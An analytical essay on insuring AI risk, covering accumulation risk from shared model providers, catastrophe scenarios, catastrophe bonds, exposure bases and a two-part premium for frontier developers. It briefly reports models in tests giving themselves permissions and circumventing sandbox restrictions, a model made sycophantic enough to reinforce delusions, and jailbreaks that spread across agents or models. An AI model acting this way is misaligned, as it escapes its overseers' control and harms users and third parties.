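Leung and colleagues assess AI risks against six conditions that make a risk insurable. Losses should be random, possible to estimate, independent of one another, limited in size, affordable to cover and unintentional. They judge that false answers and a gradual decline in a model's accuracy meet all six, but that the failure of a model many businesses share does not meet the conditions on independence, size and affordability.

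One existing product fits the first group. Munich Re backs AI companies' guarantees to their customers about a model's performance, and Leung and colleagues say the price rises with volume. Munich Re also caps its payout under each guarantee and requires regular reports, which help it notice a cluster of failures early. Charging by volume covers the ordinary failures, and the caps limit Munich Re's losses if many guarantees fail together.

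Such clusters are plausible because so many businesses depend on the same few companies. Trout and colleagues report that three model providers account for more than 80% of deployments, and three cloud companies supply roughly 60% of the cloud computing that AI agents run on. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses that use AI, and each has a 1% chance a year of an unrelated $100,000 claim. The insurer expects $10 million in claims a year, with a standard deviation of about $1 million. If 80% of these businesses are split evenly among three providers, about 2,670 depend on each one. A flaw at one provider that led to a $100,000 claim from every business that depends on it would cost $267 million, or nearly 27 years of expected claims. If only one in ten of them had a claim, the cost would still be about $27 million.

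The flaw can also be a deliberate change to a model's behavior. In 2025, OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later because the model had begun to reinforce some users' delusions. Applications can spread faults too. Researchers found a vulnerability in Agentforce, Salesforce's product for building business agents, that affected every agent built with it and could leak customer data. Security researchers found most of the known vulnerabilities before anyone exploited them on a large scale.

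In a costlier case involving ordinary software, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world in 2024. Trout cites estimates of $400 million to $1.5 billion in insured losses. Early reports suggested that cyber premiums did not rise much afterwards. Insurers can evidently absorb losses of that size from a shared failure when they are spread over a large market, but a frontier developer's insurer might have to pay most of the claims under one policy.

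Trout and colleagues also give reasons why a model failure might spread less widely than the 80% figure suggests. Each provider runs several families of models with different weaknesses, most companies that build applications keep a backup with another provider, and developers fix faults quickly. These safeguards work best against an outage, which everyone notices. They help less when a model keeps running but gives plausible wrong answers, as agents often do.

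Other shared causes would affect more than one provider. Researchers have demonstrated malicious instructions that spread from agent to agent, and single methods that bypass the safeguards of many models, though neither has caused a major loss. A court ruling could expand every developer's liability on the same day. Unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring the US general liability market close to collapse in the 1980s. Different companies' agents could also trigger harmful reactions in one another, as trading programs have done in sudden market crashes. Trout and colleagues estimate that at most fifty people worldwide study such failures full-time.

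One view is that accumulation risk from AI is currently low or manageable through exclusions, but that this will change quickly. The insurer of a business that uses AI can exclude failures of the underlying model, but to prove where a fault began, it may need detailed logs and may have to rerun the same requests on the model alone. The developer's insurer cannot use this exclusion without removing most of the cover the developer wants. One failure could lead to thousands of claims, as PYMNTS's *Is the Enterprise Insurance Market Agentic AI's Hidden Ceiling?* warns, so the developer's insurer needs a limit on the total for claims with the same cause as well as a limit on each claim.

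### Large losses with little commercial use

In 2026, several AI models entered real outside systems while developers were testing them. Hindustan Times lists agents hacking into websites among the safety incidents that have exposed the shortage of AI insurance. According to Bloomberg Law, Anthropic told investors that models have been observed giving themselves permissions and "circumventing network and sandbox restrictions" (a sandbox is a closed environment for testing software).

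A test earns no revenue and uses a tiny share of a developer's tokens, so revenue and token counts would both have registered little exposure. The incidents show that a model can reach a third party's computers before it has any paying customers, though they don't establish how likely a catastrophe is.

Deliberate misuse can also involve very little volume. Trout and colleagues describe reports from November 2025 that Chinese state-backed attackers had used Claude against dozens of targets, with the model carrying out 80–90% of the tactical work. They also quote the head of the US National Security Agency, who told senators that Anthropic's Mythos broke into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours in a demonstration. Someone who stole a model like that could use it without sending the developer any requests, so the developer's token count would exclude everything the copy did,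 as with published weights.

### How insurers price a rare disaster

Insurers have no record of past disasters to average, so they have to begin with scenarios. Trout and colleagues recommend that each scenario define the event, trace how the losses would spread and estimate the largest plausible loss, such as one an insurer should expect to be exceeded only once in 100 or 250 years. The insurer then gives each scenario a probability and works out what it would have to pay. The following hypothetical calculation is for a policy with a $500 million limit.

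| Scenario | Yearly chance | Damage | Insurer pays | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw disrupts many customers | 2% | $200 million | $200 million | $4 million |
| An attacker uses the model against a power grid | 0.5% | $3 billion | $500 million | $2.5 million |
| A thief steals and misuses the model | 0.3% | $10 billion | $500 million | $1.5 million |
| Total | | | | $8 million |

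The expected payment is 1.6% of the limit. More use would increase the damage in the first scenario but have little effect on the other two.

The insurer also needs enough capital to pay a large claim. Regulators typically require enough to survive a 1-in-200-year loss, which has a 0.5% chance of happening in any year. The two larger scenarios have a combined chance of 0.8%, above that threshold, so the insurer must be able to pay the full $500 million. If this were its only policy, it would need $492 million on top of the expected payment. If investors want an extra 7% a year for putting that money at risk, the capital charge is about $34 million, more than four times the expected payment. The premium before expenses is then $42 million, or 8.5% of the limit. An insurer with many unrelated policies could charge less, because the same capital can back both AI and hurricane policies.

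The charge for capital also makes a shared flaw more expensive to insure than unrelated mistakes with the same expected loss. Suppose there are a billion tasks and each risk has an expected loss, or pure premium, of $1 million. A once-in-200-years run of unrelated mistakes would cost only about $81,000 more than expected, so the charge for capital would be less than $6,000. The shared flaw would require $99 million of capital and a charge of $6.9 million. The insurer would therefore need about $1 million in premium for the unrelated mistakes and $7.9 million for the shared flaw.

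When insurers quote a premium as a percentage of the limit, they in effect use the limit as the exposure base. The limit is easy to verify and neither side can misreport it, but the expected payment is not proportional to it. In the example, a second policy covering the next $500 million of damage would pay only for the power grid attack and the theft. Its expected payment would be $4 million, half the first policy's. But it would need slightly more capital, $496 million instead of $492 million, so its premium would be only slightly lower, $39 million instead of $42 million.

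Trout gives typical prices for cyber insurance and for technology liability insurance, which covers mistakes in a company's technology products and services. He also estimates, from conversations with insurers, what they would charge for new cover against AI catastrophes. The last column shows each range applied to a $300 million limit.

| Type of cover | Premium as a share of the limit | Premium for a $300 million limit |
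|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 0.05–0.5% | $150,000–1.5 million |
| Technology liability | 0.3–3% | $900,000–9 million |
| AI catastrophe | 6–10% | $18–30 million |

The AI figures are rough indications because there is no established market for this cover. They apply to limits of up to a few hundred million dollars, and Trout expects that insurers would probably refuse to offer much more than $500 million. At 6–10% a year, premiums would add up to the full limit in 10 to 17 years. Much of that price pays for capital and for uncertainty about the probabilities, so insurers do not necessarily expect a disaster that often.

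Past catastrophes offer some evidence on whether insurers can estimate those probabilities well enough to sell a policy. Trout looked at four kinds of catastrophe and found that insurers did reasonably well with dangers they had recognised, even when they had little data. Cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in 2017, despite the worldwide WannaCry and NotPetya attacks that year. Life insurers had modelled pandemics and coped with COVID-19, but insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not foreseen long lockdowns and suffered heavy losses. The terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001 also surprised insurers. Low limits and exclusions explain part of the good record, because they protected insurers even where their estimates were wrong.

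Scenarios are useful even if their probability estimates are poor, because they bring a danger to insurers' attention before it produces claims. The US government already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. If several insurers priced the same event, a developer could at least see how far their estimates differed. The insurers would have to agree on which losses to count, because the choice can change the total greatly. Trout collected US cyber estimates that put insured losses at $24–30 billion and total economic losses over five years at more than $1 trillion.

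### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond moves the risk from insurers to investors. The investors put money into a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets, and the developer pays them a yearly return. If a disaster meets the bond's terms, the entity uses some or all of the money to pay for the damage. Otherwise the investors get their money back when the bond ends. Insurers already use such bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes.

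AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes them for frontier developers, with a price of

yearly payment = expected loss + risk multiple × expected loss

The payment and the expected loss are both percentages of the money investors put in. The risk multiple, which compensates investors for uncertainty, has historically been about 2 to 5, and the proposal uses 4 to 6 for AI. With an assumed expected loss of 2%, a developer would pay 10–14% a year, slightly more than Trout's range for insurance. Five developers each paying $10 million a year could together buy $360–500 million of cover.

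The result depends heavily on the assumed 2%, for which there is no claims history.

| Assumed expected loss | Yearly payment | Cover for $50 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.5–3.5% | $1.4–2 billion |
| 2% | 10–14% | $360–500 million |
| 5% | 25–35% | $140–200 million |

Trout and colleagues object that bonds still require a costly assessment of the risk, which is the hard part of insurance. Investors also know far less about a developer's models than the developer does. AI Frontiers argues that the market would supply information, because a failure to sell the bonds at plausible prices would suggest that the danger is greater than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might also stay away because they did not understand the bond or trust its terms.

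The proposal would add to each developer's payment a surcharge based on an independent index of safety practices. The surcharge would act like a rating variable for care and give developers a reason to improve. However, an index can rank one developer as safer than another without establishing whether the chance of a disaster is 0.5% or 5%.

A bond also needs a trigger, the event that releases the money. Court awards would match liability closely but could take years. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to a set amount of resources, would allow faster payment, though it might occur without much damage or not occur in a real disaster. A trigger based on losses across the whole industry would avoid arguments over which developer was responsible, but would make careful developers share the cost of others' mistakes. Leung and colleagues note that there is still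 no agreement on a suitable trigger. A hurricane has a measurable strength, whereas an outage or the withdrawal of a model may have little connection with insured losses.

AI disasters are also less attractive to investors than hurricanes because they would probably cause a sharp fall in AI companies' shares, whereas hurricanes rarely have much effect on the stock market. Investors could therefore lose money on their bonds and their shares at once. AI Frontiers suggests that they could offset the losses on shares by betting against technology stocks, which would add to their costs. Even in cyber insurance, bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover, according to Trout and colleagues. Bonds may add some money for AI catastrophes, but the developer would still need an insurer or someone else to estimate the risk.

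### What no premium can cover

Some losses are hard to insure because they would require so much capital. Insurers can assemble large sums for property they know how to value. Hindustan Times' *Data centres are straining the insurance market* reports that the largest packages for data centres cover up to $8.5 billion, 170 times Munich Re's $50 million limit for errors by AI models. Trout and colleagues think private insurers could manage an AI catastrophe in the low tens of billions of dollars, with some strain, but that losses above $50 billion are nearly uninsurable in private markets. For comparison, they estimate that the September 11 attacks cost about $150 billion, including lost economic output, and that COVID-19 caused more than $10 trillion in direct health-related losses in the United States.

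Suppose a developer has a 0.1% chance a year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The pure premium is $1 billion, which the largest developers could afford. But an insurer that promised to pay the full amount would need about $1 trillion of capital, which at 7% would cost $70 billion a year, roughly twice Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Even a developer willing to pay that would not find an insurer with that much capital. Governments can cover more because they can tax and borrow after a disaster, though they would have the same difficulty estimating its probability.

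No government can insure against human extinction either, because nobody would be left to pay or collect. Trout and colleagues suggest that covering smaller disasters with similar causes might still help, since an insurer would have a reason to demand precautions against both. But even a developer whose policy was correctly priced would pay nothing for the risk of extinction.

Insurers also refuse to cover harm that the policyholder causes on purpose. For example, the usual exclusions in directors' and officers' insurance are likely to apply if managers knowingly mislead investors about what their AI can do. Charging a higher rate would not help, because a customer who can decide whether a loss happens will buy the policy only when the payout is worth more than the premium. Insurers can cover some of the damage from crimes by outsiders, since the developer does not choose them, but such cover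 can encourage the criminals. Some researchers think that insurance against ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, has made those attacks more profitable.

Liability insurance pays only when somebody has a legal claim. Trout points out that courts handle harm poorly when it is spread over many people or has no clear chain of causes. If AI gradually made it harder for the public to find reliable news, millions of people might be slightly worse off, but few could prove what they had lost or who caused it. An insurer would expect to pay almost nothing for such harm, so the harm would add almost nothing to the premium under any exposure base.

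## How a premium for a frontier developer could combine these measures

Although insurers often stop using the standard exposure base for their largest customers, they still need a unit of exposure for frontier developers, both to adjust the premium as a developer grows and to divide shared costs among several developers. No single measure works well for every kind of loss, but an insurer can use different measures for different parts of the premium.

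### Rating a very large customer

In loss rating, the insurer calculates a large customer's premium directly from that customer's past losses. Bouska says the exposure base is then the customer itself, and the rate is its expected losses. Sherwood's *Individual Risk Rating* (2001) describes a standard plan that uses five years of claims, or as few as three if the customer has no more. A frontier developer may not have five years of relevant claims, because ChatGPT did not exist five years ago.

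Bouska's other method for large customers, composite rating, does use an exposure unit. The insurer works out the premium in the ordinary way, then divides it by a simple quantity that the customer already records. Suppose a trucking firm with hundreds of vehicles would owe $2 million under the ordinary rules and expects to drive 20 million miles. Its composite rate is 10 cents a mile. If an audit later shows that it drove 25 million miles, it pays $2.5 million.

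A composite base only has to track changes in one firm's risk during the year, whereas an ordinary base also has to reflect differences between firms. When an insurer uses miles as the composite base for a trucking firm, the ordinary calculation has already accounted for how risky that firm is compared with others. Tokens or revenue might work tolerably well as a composite base for a single developer, even though both are poor for comparing developers.

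Most customers fall between the standard rate and pure loss rating, and the insurer weights their own claims by how far it trusts them:

adjustment = [Z × actual losses + (1 − Z) × expected losses] ÷ expected losses

Z, the credibility of the customer's record, runs from 0 to 1. In Sherwood's example, the expected losses are $138,883, the actual losses are $172,547 and Z is 0.44, so the premium rises by 10.7%. The expected losses are exposure units multiplied by a rate, so the base matters unless Z is 1. The plan also caps each loss before comparing actual with expected losses, so that one freak accident doesn't distort the result. A developer with thousands of chatbot claims might eventually have a high Z for routine losses, but those claims would be of almost no use in estimating its chance of causing a catastrophe.

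Pools also need an exposure base to divide costs among their members. Sherwood describes a group of fire districts that share the cost of staff injuries, dividing it partly by each district's past claims and partly by its number of full-time-equivalent staff. Payroll would work badly because pay scales differ between districts and because some firefighters are volunteers, who can be injured but aren't paid. An insurer that charges a developer by revenue has the same problem with free users, who can contribute to losses without adding revenue.

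### Friedman's formula and US deposit insurance

Friedman proposes a pool for catastrophes. If a frontier developer caused more damage than it could pay for, the other developers would have to cover the rest, much as US insurers cover the claims of an insurer that fails. Each developer would then have a reason to watch its rivals and share safety research with them. But a developer might take more risks if its rivals had to pay, so Friedman would usually make it exhaust its own money first. Another option is to treat the rivals' payments as a loan to the developer.

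Each developer's share would depend on how risky that developer is. Friedman suggests estimating this risk with a formula that includes compute, parameter count and revenue from AI products. A shorter version of the proposal, *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, mentions only compute and revenue. Neither article gives weights for these measures.

Little is lost by leaving out parameter count, because training compute already depends on it and a formula with both would count a model's size twice. A more serious problem is that all three inputs measure how big a developer is. Friedman wants safer developers to pay less, but better safeguards would not change any of these inputs. He offers them as examples, so a full formula could add measures of how careful a developer is.

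Friedman compares his approach to that of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, or FDIC, which insures US bank deposits. The FDIC does combine many measures, but it keeps size separate from risk. It uses one measure of size and puts the rest into the rate:

charge = assessment base × risk-based rate

The base is a bank's average total assets minus its average tangible equity, which is roughly what the bank owes to others. It used to be domestic deposits. When Congress changed it in 2010, the FDIC aimed for new rates that would raise about the same total revenue.

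FDIC's *historical information assessments* (2024) lists adjusted rates for large banks of 2.5 to 42 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), so a large bank with a base of $100 billion could pay from $25 million to $420 million a year. Federal Register's *Assessment Rate Adjustment Guidelines for Large and Highly Complex Institutions* (2011) describes a weighted scorecard for large banks. It includes a performance score, which measures a bank's finances and ability to withstand stress, and a loss severity score, which measures how much its failure would cost the insurance fund. For small banks, the FDIC uses a statistical model of the chance of failure within three years. It can build this model because many small banks have failed, but nobody has a comparable record for AI developers.

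A catastrophe fund could also stop collecting contributions too soon, as the FDIC did. Once the FDIC's fund reached a certain level, the law stopped it from charging healthy, well-run banks. According to the FDIC, more than 95% of banks paid nothing for almost ten years, until Congress changed the law in 2006. A fund for AI catastrophes could go decades without a payout, and developers would probably ask to stop contributing once it looked full, even though their models might be getting more dangerous.

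### Three developers and a $100 million pool

Suppose three developers have to raise $100 million between them. Developer A runs a popular public service. Developer B sells one powerful model to a few businesses. Developer C sells ten smaller, specialised models.

| | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of largest model | 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 |
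| Tokens per month | 1,000 trillion | 50 trillion | 10 trillion |
| Models in use | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| Payment if shared by compute | $47.6 million | $47.6 million | $4.8 million |
| Payment if shared by tokens | $94.3 million | $4.7 million | $0.9 million |
| Payment if shared by models | $26.7 million | $6.7 million | $66.7 million |

B pays ten times as much under compute as under tokens, and C pays about 70 times as much under a model count as under tokens. Each measure has a known fault. Compute doesn't reflect how much people use a model, tokens don't reflect what a little-used model could do, and a model count counts a small model the same as a large one. If an insurer averages the measures as a compromise, the result depends on the weights.

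| Weights | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on all three | $56.2 million | $19.7 million | $24.1 million |
| Half compute, half tokens | $71.0 million | $26.2 million | $2.9 million |
| 80% compute, 20% tokens | $57.0 million | $39.0 million | $4.0 million |
| 20% compute, 80% tokens | $85.0 million | $13.3 million | $1.7 million |

With equal weights, C pays more than B, although B's model took ten times as much compute to train and processes five times as many tokens. Removing the model count would cut C's payment by almost nine-tenths. Each developer can work out in advance which weights would favour it, and there are no claims data to settle disputes over them. Developers could also dispute the inputs. In early 2025, *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* found only two open sets of guidelines for counting compute.

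Using a formula for shares to set premiums has another drawback. If A doubled its tokens and the developers shared the cost by tokens alone, B's payment would fall from $4.7 million to $2.4 million, although nothing about B had changed. The pool would still collect $100 million, even though the total risk had grown. Shares are better suited to a bill of known size, such as the one US reactor owners would divide after an accident.

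### A two-part premium

An insurer can avoid choosing weights by charging separately for routine and catastrophic losses:

premium = usage charge + catastrophe charge

usage charge = tokens in each class of use × rate for that class, added together

catastrophe charge = policy limit × catastrophe rate × capability factor × safeguards factor

The hypothetical usage rates below assume that each developer pays the first $1 million of every claim itself, which removes most small claims and keeps the rates low. Token counts are in trillions per year.

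| Class of use | Rate per trillion tokens | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search summaries and other low-stakes text | $500 | 10,400 | 0 | 0 |
| Chatbots and coding | $4,000 | 1,300 | 400 | 100 |
| Agents that move money or change outside systems | $30,000 | 300 | 200 | 20 |
| Usage charge | | $19.4 million | $7.6 million | $1.0 million |

A has 20 times as many tokens as B but pays only about two and a half times as much for them, because most of A's tokens are in the cheapest class.

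For catastrophes, each developer buys a further $300 million of cover. The starting rate is 8% of the limit, the middle of the 6–10% range that Trout heard from insurers. The insurer then adjusts the rate for what the developer's most capable model can do and how well the developer protects that model.

| | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% of the $300 million limit | $24 million | $24 million | $24 million |
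| Capability factor | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| Safeguards factor | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Catastrophe charge | $24 million | $36 million | $12 million |
| Usage charge | $19.4 million | $7.6 million | $1.0 million |
| Total premium before expenses | $43.4 million | $43.6 million | $13.0 million |

B pays as much as A because it has an equally capable model and weaker safeguards. Raising those safeguards to A's standard would save B $12 million a year, while turning away all its customers would save only $7.6 million.

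Training compute and the number of models don't appear in either charge, but the insurer can use them to plan its evaluations. Suppose it charges the evaluation fees from the Anthropic example, $2 million for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and $250,000 for each smaller one. A pays $2.75 million if it has one model above that level, B pays $2 million and C pays $2.5 million.

The rates and factors are guesses, so it is worth seeing how much each one matters.

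| Assumption changed | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $43.4 million | $43.6 million | $13.0 million | $100 million |
| Usage rates doubled | $62.8 million | $51.2 million | $14.0 million | $128 million |
| Catastrophe rate of 6% | $37.4 million | $34.6 million | $10.0 million | $82 million |
| Catastrophe rate of 10% | $49.4 million | $52.6 million | $16.0 million | $118 million |
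| No adjustment for capability | $38.6 million | $36.4 million | $25.0 million | $100 million |
| No adjustment for safeguards | $49.4 million | $37.6 million | $13.0 million | $100 million |

These premiums vary much less than the shares did, partly because the factors stay within a narrow range. If C's capability factor were 0.1 instead of 0.5, its whole premium would be $3.4 million. The insurer therefore has to justify its factors instead of its weights. It is hard to imagine what evidence would show that compute deserves a weight of 40%, but each factor is an estimate of something real. Claims can show that the rate for agents is too low, and tests can show that a model is more capable than the insurer thought.

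The catastrophe charge also works only if every developer carries the same limit. If C could choose a limit of $30 million, it would pay a tenth as much for catastrophe cover while posing the same danger to the public.

The premium for a business that uses someone else's model needs little more than the usage charge, adjusted for the business's own safeguards, because the business doesn't control the model's capability or security. If insurers also exclude failures at the model's provider from that business's policy, as Trout and colleagues advise, the developer's policy becomes the main place to charge for those failures.

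### Deposits, audits and changes during the year

At the start of the year, the developer would pay a deposit based on its own forecast, and the insurer would then adjust the usage charge using audited token counts. Suppose A expects its agents to use 75 trillion tokens a quarter, but use grows quickly.

| Quarter | Expected agent tokens | Actual agent tokens | Extra charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 trillion | 75 trillion | $0 |
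| 2 | 75 trillion | 150 trillion | $2.25 million |
| 3 | 75 trillion | 300 trillion | $6.75 million |
| 4 | 75 trillion | 375 trillion | $9 million |
| Year | 300 trillion | 900 trillion | $18 million |

A's usage charge nearly doubles, from $19.4 million to $37.4 million, although its total tokens rise by only 5%. If the insurer bills quarterly, it can charge for half of the increase before the last quarter begins.

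The pool of fire districts limits each member's contribution to 25% more than the year before, after allowing for any rise in the total. This cap protects a small district from an unlucky year. In a pool of AI developers, it would make the other members subsidize whichever one was growing fastest.

The catastrophe charge should change when the danger changes. Suppose B starts using a much more capable model halfway through the year, and its capability factor rises from 1.25 to 1.75. Its annual catastrophe charge rises from $36 million to $50.4 million, so it owes another $7.2 million for the remaining six months. This requires B to report the model before starting to use it.

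For routine losses, the insurer could also base the final price on actual claims, which Sherwood calls retrospective rating. In a simplified version, A might pay a fixed $4 million plus 1.1 times its claims, with a minimum of $10 million and a maximum of $40 million. It would pay $17.2 million if its claims were $12 million, and the $40 million maximum if they were $50 million. The insurer would rely less on its estimate of losses per token, and A would benefit quickly from reducing errors. But liability claims can take years to settle, so the insurer would have to recalculate the bill several times.

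This method does not work for catastrophes, because a developer would pay the minimum every year until one happened. US nuclear insurers instead refund up to 75% of premiums after considering the claims history, according to Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021) in *The Price-Anderson Act*, a draft report to Congress. They treat the whole industry as one risk over a long period, so premiums from any year can help pay for earlier or later losses. An AI insurer probably could not refund as much of an 8% rate, because most of it would go to the investors who supply the capital. A mutual could refund more if the developers supplied the capital themselves.

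### Adjusting for capability and safeguards

Nuclear insurers have set individual rates for decades with very few claims to guide them. According to Arceneaux and colleagues, these insurers consider the reactor's type, use, size, location, containment and operating history. Size and location usually affect the premium most. To assess operating history, the insurer compares each reactor's record of radioactive releases, regulatory performance and abnormal events with the records of all the other reactors it covers, then gives a credit or adds a charge. The insurers acknowledge that underwriting judgement is the main factor.

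American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety* describes how the insurer also sends engineers to inspect sites and collect information for rating, alongside inspections by the government regulator and an industry body. An AI insurer would need similar access to a developer's security arrangements and unreleased models.

Insurers' judgement seems to have worked fairly well for reactors. Trout (2026) reports in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that by the 1970s insurers estimated the frequency of serious incidents at about one in 400 reactor-years, which turned out to be the right order of magnitude. The latest government report at the time estimated one in 20,000. But about 95 reactors accumulate 400 reactor-years in just over four years, whereas five frontier developers would need 80 years to accumulate 400 developer-years, and their models would have changed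 radically by then.

In 2019, the average premium for $450 million of cover at a nuclear site with one reactor was $987,000, or 0.22% of the limit. The 8% rate in the AI example is about 36 times as high, and much of it is a charge for uncertainty. If insurers could learn to judge developers as well as they judge reactors, the largest saving might come from a lower starting rate for all developers.

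An insurer can make its adjustments less arbitrary by rewarding things it can check. Sherwood contrasts two schedules. A standard general liability schedule allows adjustments of up to 10% either way for the condition and care of premises and up to 2% for a safety programme, with a total limit of 25%. It leaves much to the underwriter's opinion. A schedule for roller skating rinks gives a 10% credit for floor supervision if the rink meets every item on a list, and no credit otherwise. The list includes one supervisor for every 200 skaters, a distinctive uniform, a minimum age of 18 and written training. The insurer can check compliance by audit or surprise inspection.

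A schedule for developers could work the same way. For example, a developer might earn a credit if no single employee can copy a model's weights, or if an agent cannot send a large payment without human approval. Trout and colleagues recommend that the industry develop a rating schedule for AI agents, like the one US insurers use to grade local fire protection. But a developer can satisfy every item on a checklist and still be careless about something that isn't on it.

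Safety evaluations test the model directly. An evaluation of dangerous capabilities might measure how much a model helps someone trying to break into a power company, and could inform the capability factor. A test of safeguards might measure how long experts take to get the model to help them, and could inform the safeguards factor. The insurer should keep the two factors separate, because a developer's models can improve on one without improving on the other. Trout and colleagues report that AI agents have been gaining capability faster than reliability.

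Neither test measures the probability of a disaster. If experts needed 10 hours to get past last year's safeguards and now need 100, the model is presumably safer, but nobody knows whether the yearly chance of a disaster has fallen by 10% or 90%. The insurer still has to decide whether to apply a factor of 0.9 or 0.5 for that improvement.

A single capability score would be simpler to put into a contract. One candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

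perplexity = 1 ÷ the typical probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next

Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model assigns to each successive token in a text. If that mean is 25%, the perplexity is 4. A better model has a lower perplexity. An auditor could measure it cheaply, before anyone uses the model, on text that the developer has never seen.

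However, perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at carrying out a long task, such as a cyberattack, without making it better at predicting text. If the catastrophe charge depended on perplexity, a developer could add that ability without paying a higher charge. The insurer might use perplexity to detect that a new model is very different from the last one, but should base the price on tests of dangerous capabilities.

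### Whether insurers can price care

The safeguards factor works only if an insurer can tell a careful developer from a careless one. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubt that insurers can, in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*. Cyber insurers have relied on long questionnaires, which often miss how a company has actually set up protections such as encryption. Most premiums therefore depend on revenue or industry, and a company that spends more on security often gets no discount. A more thorough inspection would help, but brokers and customers push for a light one, and an insurer that insists on thoroughness may lose business to a competitor.

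Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be harder still. Few insurers employ people who can examine these systems, and experts don't agree on which safeguards work. Past claims may also be a poor guide to future losses. In 2019 and 2020, a surge in ransomware surprised cyber insurers, and premiums doubled or tripled for many of their customers.

Trout, who works for a company that arranges AI insurance, replies that cyber insurers have started to solve the information problem. They now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on an annual form, and they agree on some basic requirements, such as two-factor authentication. Testing a live AI system is also much cheaper than testing a reactor. He argues that even if insurers cannot price individual systems accurately, premiums based on company size, scale of deployment and sector will still rise with a developer's activity level. Paying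 now for possible future damage gives a developer a reason to do less of whatever creates it.

In the three-developer example, removing the safeguards factor leaves Trout's effect in place, because A still pays more when its agents do more. But the effect is small, since few developers would turn away customers to lower their premium by so little. A rate of $30,000 per trillion tokens is 3 cents per million, or about 3% of the average token price in September 2026. For low-stakes text, the rate is a twentieth of a cent per million.

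Crude pricing also discourages only the activity it measures. A charge on revenue or tokens discourages serving customers, but the chance of a catastrophe may depend more on training a dangerous model, using it inside the company or storing it carelessly. Trout's argument holds for catastrophes only if the premium rises when a developer builds a more dangerous model, so the capability factor matters even if the insurer gives up on measuring care.

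Schwarcz and Wolff have the stronger case on care itself for now. A cautious insurer could start with a narrow safeguards factor and widen it as the evidence improves. It could also offer a discount to developers that give it access to logs, incident reports and unreleased models, because it can verify access much more easily than safety. The FDIC proposed a similar discount for large banks in June 2026, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC proposes to adjust assessment methodologies, rate schedules* (2026). A bank's rate would fall by up to one basis point if it shared information that would help the agency manage and sell the bank if it fails. On a base of $100 billion, a full basis point is worth $10 million a year.

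Trout prefers a mutual insurer owned by the developers, with premiums that depend on each member's risk profile and activity level. Its members would understand the technology, and each would lose money if another were careless. But they would also be competitors and might resist showing one another their models, so the mutual would need independent staff to test the models.

The two-part premium could also determine how much each developer pays after a disaster. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual owned by US nuclear operators, can demand up to ten times each member's annual premium if losses exceed its funds. It has never done so, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *AM Best Affirms Credit Ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited and Subsidiary*. Under the same rule, the three developers, who pay $100 million a year in premiums, could owe up to another $1 billion: $434 million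 from A, $436 million from B and $130 million from C. The nuclear mutual requires members to have an investment-grade credit rating or put up collateral, so that they can pay if called on. A young developer like C might find it harder to meet that condition than to pay the premium.
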